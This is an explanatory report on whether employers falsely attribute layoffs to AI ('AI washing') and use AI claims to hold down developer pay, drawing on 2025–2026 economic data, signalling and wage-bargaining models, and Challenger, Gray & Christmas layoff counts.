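# Whether firms use claims about AI productivity to justify layoffs and lower developer pay in a downturn

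## The dispute and the state of the economy behind it

Since 2023, dozens of large employers have justified layoffs by saying that artificial intelligence lets a smaller team do the same work. Economists, unions and even some AI executives reply that many of the cuts would have come anyway. Outsiders have little evidence to judge by, because only the company knows what its AI tools do each day, how fast orders are coming in, and what its finance department wanted before anyone mentioned AI. Software developers are near the centre of the dispute because current AI systems write and test code well, and because many of these employers also build or sell AI.

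Critics use the term "AI washing" for attributing job cuts to AI when the firm would have made them anyway for other reasons. The term, modeled on "greenwashing", originally meant overstating how much AI a product contained. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced penalties totaling $400,000 against two investment advisers for AI washing in this original sense. According to the SEC (2024), one of them, Delphia, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data in AI that predicted which companies would do well, but it had no such capability. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

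The newer accusation is much harder to prove than the one against Delphia, where a regulator can look for the prediction system and find that it didn't exist. Checking a firm's claim that AI led to a layoff requires knowing what the firm would have done without AI, which nobody observes. A company can use excellent AI tools every day and still be AI washing if it blames AI for job cuts it made because sales fell.

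### Who alleges it and who disputes it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known remark on the subject at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Fortune, he said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". He did not know the proportions. Critics of the layoffs usually quote only his first point.

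Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had gone further a month earlier. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported its suspicion that some firms "dress up layoffs as a good news story" to avoid admitting to past over-hiring. Oxford Economics mainly argued that if AI were replacing labour at scale, output per remaining worker should be accelerating, and generally it was not. This is a fair test of mass replacement but a poor test of any single layoff announcement, because between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in an ordinary month, and a few thousand real replacements would not show up in national productivity.

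J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, and his team asked companies announcing AI-driven layoffs whether they had a mature AI system running that could replace the affected roles. "Nine out of 10 times, the answer is no," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. This is more direct evidence, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the headlines drew. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* defines AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". A manager who cuts staff now because they sincerely expect AI to take over the work next year would also answer no. Gownder's finding shows that most of these firms had not yet automated the affected roles, but not whether their managers believed what they said.

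The executives who made the cuts are on the other side of the dispute. Jack Dorsey, co-founder of the payments company Block, dismissed 4,000 workers in February 2026 and said that a significantly smaller team using the company's new tools could do more and do it better. That April, Evan Spiegel of Snap cited AI when he announced about 1,000 layoffs, roughly 16% of the workforce. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is often cited alongside them for his warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but a forecast cannot establish why a firm has already cut jobs.

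The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson offered a more substantial reply in February 2026, when he pointed to a gap between jobs and output. Revised figures had reduced US job gains for 2025 to 181,000, while estimates at the time put fourth-quarter economic growth at 3.7%. He interpreted this gap, together with a 2.7% rise in productivity over the year, as the first gains from AI. Later data have weakened part of that case. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at only 0.2%.

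Some sceptics who doubt that AI is behind the layoffs still think it is reducing hiring. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times carried in 2026, that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible. But she thought AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring, because staff could do a little more and companies "got away with not hiring at the usual rate".

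Most of these judgements date from the first eight months of 2026, and several concern cuts made in 2025. AI programming tools improved greatly during and after that period, so a finding that companies had nothing ready to replace their staff in January is weak evidence about a layoff in November.

### Four explanations of an AI-attributed layoff

An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not the reason is true. There are four main explanations for one:

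- Realised substitution: AI already does work that the dismissed people did. Salesforce, which sells business software, gave this account when it eliminated 4,000 customer support roles in 2025 and credited its own AI agents.
- An anticipatory cut: managers expect AI to do the work later. HP has said that its AI initiatives will lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts by 2028.
- A cut to fund AI spending: the firm wants the money for chips, data centres or AI staff, and AI takes over none of the work. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI".
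- Cover: weak demand, past over-hiring, debt or offshoring caused the cut, and the firm explains it by AI. The Australian Services Union makes this charge against the airline Qantas, which announced 850 job cuts in November 2026.

Of these explanations, only cover is AI washing in the strict sense. The two in the middle of the list matter because public debate tends to skip them and treat every cut without a working AI system behind it as a lie. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that the headline blames AI, but in the text underneath the company often says only that it expects AI to handle the work. Atlassian was similarly open in its statement about where the money would go. The headline is partly responsible if readers took either kind of announcement to mean that machines had replaced people.

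A single layoff can also have several causes. Suppose a firm with 100 developers loses some customers and needs the output of only 90. Its AI tools already save the work of five more, and its managers bet that the tools will save another five by next year, so they dismiss 20. Half the cut is then ordinary cost cutting, a quarter reflects work AI already saves, and a quarter is a bet on future savings. A press release attributing the layoffs to AI would be only partly true.

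Even this arithmetic is too simple, because causes can depend on one another. A firm may have had good AI tools for a year but kept everyone on until a bad quarter forced it to look for savings. It would not have laid anyone off without the bad quarter, but it could spare those workers only because it had the tools, so there is no good way to say what percentage of the layoffs was due to AI. S&P Global similarly concluded from its own research in 2026 that recent reductions in headcount could not be attributed solely to AI, and that in many cases other factors were probably at least as important.

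People can also lose their jobs because of AI that does none of their work. Investors marked down many software companies in 2026 because they feared that AI would undercut the companies' products, and several of those companies then cut staff. Cuts whose savings went into AI were made to fund AI spending. If the savings only restored the profit margin, the cause was a weaker business, and an employer that described the cuts as AI efficiency was using AI as cover, even though AI had caused the trouble.

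### Whether there is a downturn

The dispute arises from a suspicion that firms use AI to explain cuts that a weak economy forced on them, but general figures for the United States do not show a recession. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. According to Brown, growth had almost stopped in the first and fourth quarters of 2025, at 0.1% and 0.2%.

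The labour market is harder to interpret. Unemployment was low by historical standards, at 4.1% in October 2026 and 4.0% in November. Yet Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that revisions took another 78,000 off the two previous months. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that an economy with almost no idle workers cannot add many jobs. Other economists found it confusing, and according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026), they still expected interest rates to rise, which central banks do not usually do in a slump.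 Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while inflation was 3.7%, so the average worker's pay lost value even without a recession.

Layoffs are not unusually common either. First-time claims for US unemployment benefits fell in July 2026 to their lowest weekly level since 1969. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 41% fewer announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, although the November total was the highest for that month since 2022. Economists have called this a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which people with jobs mostly keep them but people without jobs struggle to find one.

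The output and unemployment figures for late 2026 do not show a broad decline. They are a better guide to the current economy than official recession dates, which can come long after a recession starts. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates recessions, looking for a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It did not announce until December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

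Britain's labour market is weaker, though again mainly in hiring. The Office for National Statistics' *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) described the labour market in October as "broadly flat in 2026". Unemployment was 4.6% in July to September, according to EconoTimes' *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September* (2026), and the employment rate edged up to 75.4%. But vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October, the lowest outside the pandemic since 2014, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). British postings on the job site Indeed were down 12.6% on the year in July, compared with a 2.8% fall in the United States.

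AI is not an obvious cause of much of that British weakness. Smaller firms account for most of the fall in vacancies, and they tell statisticians that higher labour costs may be holding back recruitment. The government raised employers' social security contributions in April 2025. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, noted that hospitality and retail had lost 140,000 jobs in a year, and language models cannot do work such as waiting tables.

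### The slump in technology hiring and its causes

The word "downturn" does fit one part of the economy, the technology industry. Technology companies hired rapidly in 2020 and 2021, then stopped. Meta, which owns Facebook, roughly doubled its staff to about 87,000 between the end of 2019 and the autumn of 2022, then laid off 11,000 of them. US job postings for software developers on Indeed were more than twice their pre-pandemic level in early 2022 and about a third below it by early 2025.

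Generative AI cannot have started this slump. Meta announced its layoffs on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the coding assistants then on sale did little more than complete lines and short functions. Generative AI may have prolonged or deepened the slump later, but any assessment of that has to account for five other causes.

The first is over-hiring. *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* (Rumage, 2026) describes technology firms in 2021, with plenty of venture capital, outbidding one another for staff to serve growth that never came. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told Rumage that there had never been enough demand to justify the hiring, and that companies were now happy to shed people "with AI as the façade". Over-hiring explains the cuts of 2022 and 2023 well, but it explains less each year because firms that have already been through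 several rounds of layoffs have fewer surplus staff left from 2021.

Interest rates rose at the same time. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, and the Bank of England raised its rate almost as much. Higher rates affect technology firms more than most, since investors value them for profits expected years ahead. At an interest rate of 1%, a profit of $100 in ten years' time is worth about $90 today; at 5% it is worth about $61. As rates rose, projects that had justified a team of developers no longer did, and start-ups found it harder to raise money for wages. In December 2026, CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) still listed interest rates, along with inflation, among employers' difficulties.

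A change in US tax law is less familiar outside the industry. Until 2022 a company could deduct the cost of developing software from its taxable income in the year it spent the money. From the 2022 tax year, a law passed in 2017 required firms to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad. A small firm with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developer wages would have made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the wages in the first year. Its taxable profit would be $900,000, and at the 21% corporate rate it would owe $189,000. The burden eased as deductions from earlier years accumulated, but a young company short of cash might not last that long. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025, for domestic work only. The rule is therefore a plausible cause of American cuts between 2022 and 2025 but a poor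 explanation for those of 2026. It could have affected British developers only through American employers.

Tariffs came too late to have started the slump, since the large US increases date from 2025. Software companies import little, so tariffs affect them mostly through customers who postpone spending. In 2025 employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 US job cuts and AI for more than 54,000, a gap that economists found hard to believe, according to HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*. Peter Cohan of Babson College suggested to Rumage that one reason for the gap is that companies that blame tariffs risk an attack from the Trump administration.

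Unlike the other causes, offshoring continues the work but moves it to lower-paid workers in another country. The same round of cuts can easily involve both offshoring and AI. Qantas presented its cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture, and the same plan sends some corporate functions overseas. Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*, found a similar combination at the telecommunications company Telstra, which reduced roles in its AI joint venture with Accenture and moved some of the work to India. Other Australian businesses have cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without explicitly blaming AI.

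## What economic theory predicts about blaming AI

Over-hiring, interest rates, tax and offshoring can each explain why a technology firm cut staff, but not why it would attribute the cuts to AI. Economists have no theory specifically about that choice, but they have older work on claims that outsiders cannot check, on when firms adopt new technology, and on how pay depends on the alternatives available to the firm and the worker.

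### Why a free claim tells investors little

Suppose two software companies each lay off a tenth of their staff, one because AI tools now do those employees' work and the other because it has lost customers. Investors would value the first at $1.2 billion and the second at $800 million if they could tell them apart, but they see only the layoffs. If the two kinds of company are equally common, investors will value each at $1 billion.

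Now suppose each company can add a sentence to its press release saying that AI has made the jobs unnecessary. If investors believed the sentence, it would add $400 million to a company's value, so the struggling company would use it too. Investors can foresee this, so they stop believing the sentence, and both companies are worth $1 billion again. Economists call this pooling, where good and bad firms send the same message and investors learn nothing from it.

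The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 what it takes to escape pooling, using education as his example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and a degree helps them only if it costs less able people more effort to get one. For the layoff claim, call the gain from being believed G, which is $400 million here. The claim separates the two companies only if

cost to the efficient company < G < cost to the struggling company.

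A company's claim that AI productivity led to layoffs is believable only if making the claim hurts an untruthful company more than a truthful one. This condition fails if the claim hurts neither company or hurts both equally. Public anger about AI layoffs therefore does not make the claims more believable, because it hurts a truthful company as much as an untruthful one.

Under pooling, an outsider cannot tell from the wording which claims are true, although half of them are in the example. Pooling also puts pressure on honest managers to mention AI, because once most companies do, a company that doesn't may look as if it is hiding something. The argument assumes that investors prefer an AI explanation to an admission of weak sales, which researchers can test by looking at share prices after the announcements.

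Audits are one of several things that could make a false claim about AI riskier for a firm than a true one. An auditor could check how many customer queries or code changes the AI system handled before the firm cut jobs or pay. This would work well when a firm claims that AI already does the work, but an auditor has little to inspect when managers only expect AI to do it in two years' time.

Legal liability deters false claims only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If a regulator detects one false claim in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain, or $4 billion in the example. The two advisers that the SEC penalised in 2024 paid a combined $400,000. A smaller penalty might still deter executives if they had to pay it personally, since they receive only part of the gain. But forecasts are the hardest claims to audit, and they are also among the hardest to punish because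 US securities law protects many that carry suitable warnings.

A company's later results are the most natural check on its claim that AI made layoffs possible. If AI really does the work, the company can keep serving its customers with fewer people, while a struggling company will report falling sales whatever reason it gave for the layoffs. The risk of being found out deters only managers who expect to still be at the company when the results arrive and who don't need to raise money or collect a bonus before then.

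Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, applied Spence's condition to what Chinese listed companies say about their AI capabilities. They argue that generative AI has made the problem worse, because any company can now produce a sophisticated account of its technology at almost no cost. They therefore look for evidence that is expensive to fake, such as patents, the recruitment of AI specialists, research spending and computing equipment. This evidence would be less useful for judging whether AI explains layoffs, because a company that cuts staff to pay for data centres can show all of it and still have no AI doing the dismissed workers' jobs.

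### Why firms reorganise when demand is weak

If firms adopt new technology in bad quarters, then a layoff in a bad quarter is not evidence that AI had nothing to do with it, though critics often treat it that way. Suppose a team of developers would need a month to reorganise its work around AI tools, and the change would save the firm $100,000. With equally good tools in both cases, the firm would put off the change in a boom, when the team could earn $150,000 in that month, and go ahead in a slump, when the team could earn only $40,000.

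Economists have proposed other reasons for the same pattern. Managers may shift their focus from growth to efficiency when sales stop rising, and a bad year may make layoffs easier to justify. Recessions also close some of the least productive firms, and newer firms with more modern methods replace them.

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, tested the idea on the recession of 2007–09. "Routine-biased" change means that machines or overseas workers take over tasks that follow set rules, while demand rises for people who can do the remaining tasks. Hershbein and Kahn's working paper, first issued in 2016, used nearly 100 million online job adverts from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 US metropolitan areas. The economists estimated how hard the recession hit each area from its earlier mix of industries and how those industries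 fared nationally. They then compared an area hit harder than 90% of the others with one hit harder than only 10%.

Employers in the badly hit areas became choosier. Between 2007 and 2010 the share of adverts that asked for some level of education rose by 5.4 percentage points more there than in lightly hit areas, and the share that asked for experience rose by 5.0 points more. The shares that asked for computer skills and for analytical skills each rose by about 2 points more. In 2007 about a third of adverts in both Detroit and Pittsburgh asked for education. By 2010 that share had risen by nearly 10 points more in Detroit, which the recession hit much harder, than in Pittsburgh.

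By 2015, unemployment in the two groups of areas had converged again, but about three-quarters of the extra education requirements and 85% of the extra experience requirements remained. The firms that had raised their requirements most by 2010 mostly kept them high. Employers in badly hit areas also bought more personal computers per worker, though a few extreme cases inflate the average. The firms that invested most also raised their requirements most.

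The effect on jobs depended on the kind of work. Factory and other manual routine jobs in badly hit areas had more layoffs, and employment in them stayed low. Clerical, administrative and sales jobs came to require more skill, but their numbers did not fall relative to other areas, and their relative wages rose a little. So even a real reorganisation around new technology need not reduce the number of office jobs. Software development is closer to office work, but the comparison is imperfect because AI agents in late 2026 can finish many programming tasks unaided, while a personal computer in 2010 could not do a clerk's whole task.

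The main rival explanation is that employers opportunistically raise job requirements when many people are looking for work. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2015) found that where more jobseekers were available, requirements rose within occupations and even for the same job title at the same firm. To separate the supply of workers from local demand, they used the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which sent veterans into some local labour markets for reasons unrelated to employers' needs. A later version, *Upskilling*, estimated that the rise in unemployment accounted for 18% to 25% of the increase in skill requirements.

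Hershbein and Kahn replied that the opportunism argument relied too heavily on a brief dip in requirements in 2012, and that their own results held after controlling for the supply of skilled workers. The two findings are compatible, since technology could still explain much of the increase if opportunism explains a quarter of it.

Other weaknesses are harder to answer. Adverts record what employers asked for, which may differ from whom they hired. Hershbein and Kahn had only one year of adverts from before the recession and none from 2008 or 2009, so they could not check directly whether requirements were already rising faster in the areas that later suffered most. Their evidence that the higher requirements lasted also runs only to 2015. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Emerging Degree Reset* (2022) found employers dropping degree requirements in a wide range of jobs as workers became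 scarce, as one would expect if employers had raised them opportunistically.

Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, compared employment in routine and other occupations through the business cycle over about 35 years. Essentially all the job losses in routine occupations occurred in downturns. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09, output recovered well before employment did, and the routine jobs that never returned can account for the delay.

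The coincidence in timing is striking, but it cannot show alone that technology removed the jobs. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in most recessions for ordinary reasons. Moving work overseas could produce the same pattern, and is usually counted as part of "routine-biased" change. Hershbein and Kahn, who agree with the general argument, called an earlier version of this evidence only suggestive.

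This research implies that a layoff that coincides with falling sales may still be due to technology, so the timing does not prove that the firm is using AI as an excuse. Adopting AI in the same year does not prove that AI caused the layoff either, because opportunism and reorganisation look alike at first. The difference shows when demand returns, because a firm that has really reorganised can grow without refilling the old posts. The research applies better to the slump in technology hiring than to the whole economy, because the United States was not in recession in 2026.

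### How the threat of AI can lower pay

An employer can profit from a claim about AI without dismissing anyone. The standard economic account of pay bargaining starts from each side's fallback, which is what that side would get if the talks failed. Let p be the value of what a worker produces in a year, w the worker's pay, and b the worker's fallback, such as the salary at another firm. Let f be the firm's fallback, which is what it would earn from the same position by using AI, after paying for the AI.

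If the two sides agree, the worker is better off by w − b. The firm keeps p − w but gives up f, so it is better off by p − w − f. Adding the two gains gives p − b − f, the total to share. If the worker's bargaining power is β, a number between 0 and 1, the worker gets the fallback plus that share of the total:

w = b + β(p − b − f)

which rearranges to

w = (1 − β)b + β(p − f).

Suppose a developer produces $200,000 a year, could earn $100,000 elsewhere, and has the same bargaining power as the firm (β = 0.5).

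| Situation | Output p | Worker's fallback b | Firm's fallback f | Pay w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do the job at all | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Both sides believe AI could partly replace the developer | $200,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $130,000 |
| A slump makes other jobs worse | $200,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $140,000 |
| The slump and the belief in AI together | $200,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
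| AI also raises the developer's output | $240,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $150,000 |

The belief in AI lowers the developer's pay by $20,000 a year even though the firm replaces nobody. With f at $40,000, replacing the developer would be a mistake, because employing the developer at $130,000 leaves the firm $70,000. The firm would use AI instead only if f rose above $100,000, because then no salary would suit both sides.

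Even if AI is useless for the job, the developer still settles for $130,000 when both sides negotiate as if it were worth $40,000. If the developer is sceptical and holds out for $150,000, a firm that is bluffing should give in, since it would otherwise lose $50,000 of profit. This is the same signalling problem with staff as the audience, because firms without useful AI have the same reason to claim it as firms with it. A layoff may persuade the remaining staff more than talk does, even if weak sales caused it, so an announcement written for investors can also affect the next pay talks.

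Lower pay alone is not enough to identify which force caused it. A slump lowers the developer's salary by $10,000 even if nobody mentions AI, and the last row of the table shows that useful AI can leave pay unchanged, because the developer's higher output offsets the firm's better fallback. The formula also describes a new negotiation between two people, whereas employers seldom cut existing salaries outright. The pressure would more likely appear as smaller raises and lower offers to new staff, and researchers can check developer pay data for both.

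Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, built this kind of threat into a model of the whole economy. In *Robots or Workers?*, an early version, a firm with an open position can hire a person or adopt a robot, which strengthens its bargaining position with applicants. That option also makes opening positions more worthwhile, so the threat that holds down pay can also encourage job creation. The San Francisco Fed's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a summary for general readers, linked the mechanism to the long fall in workers' share of US national income.

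In the published model (Leduc and Liu 2024), the threat of automation is weaker in slumps than in booms, so it holds wages down less when the economy shrinks than when it grows. This complicates the accusation that employers use AI to lower pay in a downturn. The developer example shows one possible reason. When a slump lowers the developer's fallback to $80,000, AI has to be worth $120,000, up from $100,000, before it is a better choice than a human, because people have become cheaper to employ.

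This appears to conflict with the evidence that firms reorganise in slumps, but both can be true if weak demand discourages most investment while pushing some struggling firms to change anyway. AI in 2026 also differs from the robots in the model because its abilities improved quickly for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. The firm's fallback could therefore improve at the same time as developers' own fallback gets worse, as in the $120,000 case.

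Leduc and Liu tested whether their model could reproduce broad swings in unemployment and wages, but they did not observe employers making threats. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, came closer by comparing US workers' wages with an index of how easily machines could do their jobs. He found that the threat lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and lowered them more where unions were stronger. In the formula, each dollar added to f lowers pay by β, so the same threat lowers pay more for workers with more bargaining power, which would explain the second finding.

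*Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) found, by contrast, that exposure to robots in German manufacturing increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. A likely reason is that a strong union can make workers harder to replace, which keeps f low. Few American developers have a union, so the German result is more worrying for them in this respect. Neither study covers generative AI, and an index of how automatable a job is may also reflect other reasons why its pay has stagnated.

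### How real gains can still lead to too many layoffs

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an economy in which AI works exactly as promised and firms still lay off more people than is good for the firms themselves. This happens because workers are also customers. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only part of the loss when its former staff spend less, because most of that loss falls on its competitors. The public dispute, by contrast, tends to assume that the layoffs make economic sense if AI really does the work.

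In the paper's example, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves the firm $70. Dismissed workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore leaves a worker with $70 less income and the industry with $35 less spending. If seven equal firms compete, the one that automated loses only $5 of that spending.

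Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm goes on. Let the cost of adapting the next task rise by $1 with each percentage point of tasks already automated. A firm acting alone stops when that cost reaches $65, its $70 saving less its own $5 loss, and so automates 65% of its tasks. If all seven firms could commit to a common limit, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. In general the excess is

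ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

where ℓ is the spending lost per automated task, N is the number of firms and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. With the common limit, automation would add about $6 to each firm's profit for every $100 of its original wage bill. Without one it adds less than $2.

Firms in the model cannot solve the problem by promising each other to automate less. They all foresee the damage, but each does better by automating regardless of what the others do, so the promises would not hold. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss imposed on other firms, would fully correct the problem. Better AI makes the problem worse in the model, because each firm also automates to take sales from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when all firms do it.

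The result depends on several assumptions. The basic model has one industry, one period and several identical, competing firms. Wages are fixed, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and dismissed workers recover only part of their lost pay. The excess automation disappears if there is only one firm, because that firm bears the whole loss. It also disappears if dismissed workers find equally well-paid jobs. If they find better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that flexible wages and spending by owners would shrink the excess but normally not remove it.

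For software, the example's least plausible assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products. Developers spend most of their pay on housing, food and other things that software companies do not sell. If the share were 2%, the excess in the example would shrink from 30 percentage points to about one. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a one-industry model understates the excess. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on mass layoffs across the economy, and in that case a central bank or government might restore some of the lost spending. US unemployment was still low in late 2026, so job losses on that scale had not happened.

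Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose testing for the trap by looking for profits that fall while firms lay off large numbers of people, because technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Timing would matter, since a firm using AI as cover may have falling profits before its layoffs, while the trap would reduce profits afterwards. The test could also miss milder cases, such as the seven-firm example, where profits rise by less than they could have. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that the effect may so far be too small to detect, and they present the model as a warning about a weakness in the economy. They mention Block's layoffs and its chief executive's explanation as signs that firms are heading that way, but the mathematics would be the same if that explanation were false.

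The basic version also fixes how much each firm produces, so cheaper production never leads to more sales. In *Displacement Is Endogenous*, Fofanah (2026) relaxed this assumption in a simulation of 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. When customers responded strongly to lower prices, firms expanded and AI barely raised unemployment, but when customers responded weakly, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. A tool that halves the cost of a program therefore need not reduce developer employment if customers then order twice as many.

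Fofanah's simulation also shows how AI can reduce human employment without layoffs. When AI cost as much as a human worker, firms dismissed nobody to make room for it, but 27.7 fewer people had jobs because firms filled openings with AI. The simulation uses invented values and fixed wages, so its numbers don't describe any actual labour market. But if real firms behave similarly, layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, and Lisa Simon could be right both to doubt the announcements and to blame AI for weak hiring.

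### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations of an AI-attributed layoff predict different conditions before the cut and different results after it. Output per employee is the easiest measure to misread, because it can rise without any AI. A firm with 100 developers and enough orders for 90 can dismiss ten and raise output per employee by 11%. Realised substitution predicts that total output holds up even though the dismissed people had been busy. Predictions about pay are the weakest for telling the explanations apart, because a slump and a belief in AI push pay in the same direction.

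The table describes pure cases, and each entry means a difference from similar firms that made no such cut.

| Explanation | Profits before the cut | Jobs cut | Later hiring | Output per employee | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realised substitution | Can be strong or weak | Jobs whose tasks AI already does | The old posts stay closed even when orders grow | Rises while total output holds or grows | Falls where AI can replace people; may rise where it makes them more productive |
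| Anticipatory cut | Can be strong or weak | Jobs that managers expect AI to do | Stays low if the bet succeeds; the firm rehires if it fails | Little lasting gain until the tools work; service or output may suffer first | May come under pressure early, if staff believe the forecast |
| Cut to fund AI spending | Often healthy, but AI investment strains cash | Lower-priority work, whether or not AI can do it | Grows for AI specialists and stays low elsewhere | No early gain from AI; total output may fall where the firm cut | Rises for AI specialists; changes little for others |
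| Cover | Weak or falling, or under pressure from debt or surplus staff | Weak products, surplus staff or expensive locations | Recovers with demand, or resumes abroad | Rises only as far as the firm had idle staff | Falls broadly if other employers are also cutting |

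## What employers state in announcements and legal filings

Employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the planned US job cuts they announced between January and November 2026. By early 2026, more than 160 companies had filed a compulsory New York form that includes a question about automation, and none blamed automation for any of their job cuts. The announcements and filings count different things, and employers write them for different readers.

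### How Challenger compiles its count

Most news reports about AI layoffs take their numbers from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm whose main business is helping dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) covers nearly 450 separate job-cut plans tracked that month.

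Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) cautioned that Challenger does not verify employers' reasons for cuts and that announced cuts do not always become job losses. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) also cautioned that Challenger's count does not separate layoffs due soon from those planned for later. If a company says it will cut 5,000 jobs over four years, all 5,000 enter the total in the month of the announcement.

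Challenger also assigns a single reason to each round of layoffs. If a firm dismisses 20 developers, ten because it lost customers and ten because of AI, Challenger attributes either all 20 cuts to AI or none. It has little alternative unless the employer provides a breakdown.

Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) show how much the count of AI-related job cuts depends on wording. Visa announced a 7% reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. The hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger listed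 the 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". The AI figure can therefore include cuts Visa made in anticipation of AI's effects and leave out cuts at Montefiore, where AI may already have replaced nurses.

### A rising share of a falling total

Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. By the end of 2025, employers had cited it for 71,825 cuts, 54,836 of them in 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). They cited it for another 142,393 from January to November 2026, bringing the total since 2023 to 214,218, the figure Human Resources Director took from Challenger's report of 3 December.

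| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 5% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
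| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Challenger's cumulative totals imply the AI figure for September. The June figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026).

Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41% lower than a year earlier. More than half of that drop came from government. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, accounted for 293,753 planned layoffs, and nothing similar happened in 2026. Outside government, announced cuts fell by about 22%.

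The share of job cuts attributed to AI rose partly because cuts for other reasons fell. Outside government, cuts for all other reasons fell by about 280,000, while those attributed to AI rose by about 88,000. If the other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share of the non-government total in 2026 would have been 15% instead of 21%, still more than double the 6% of a year earlier.

Some of the remaining growth may come from employers naming AI more plainly. Challenger uses a "possibly AI" category when an employer blames new technology and only alludes to AI. It put 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025 and 12 in the first seven months of 2026. Adding the category to the AI figure in both years reduces the growth from 160% to about 90%.

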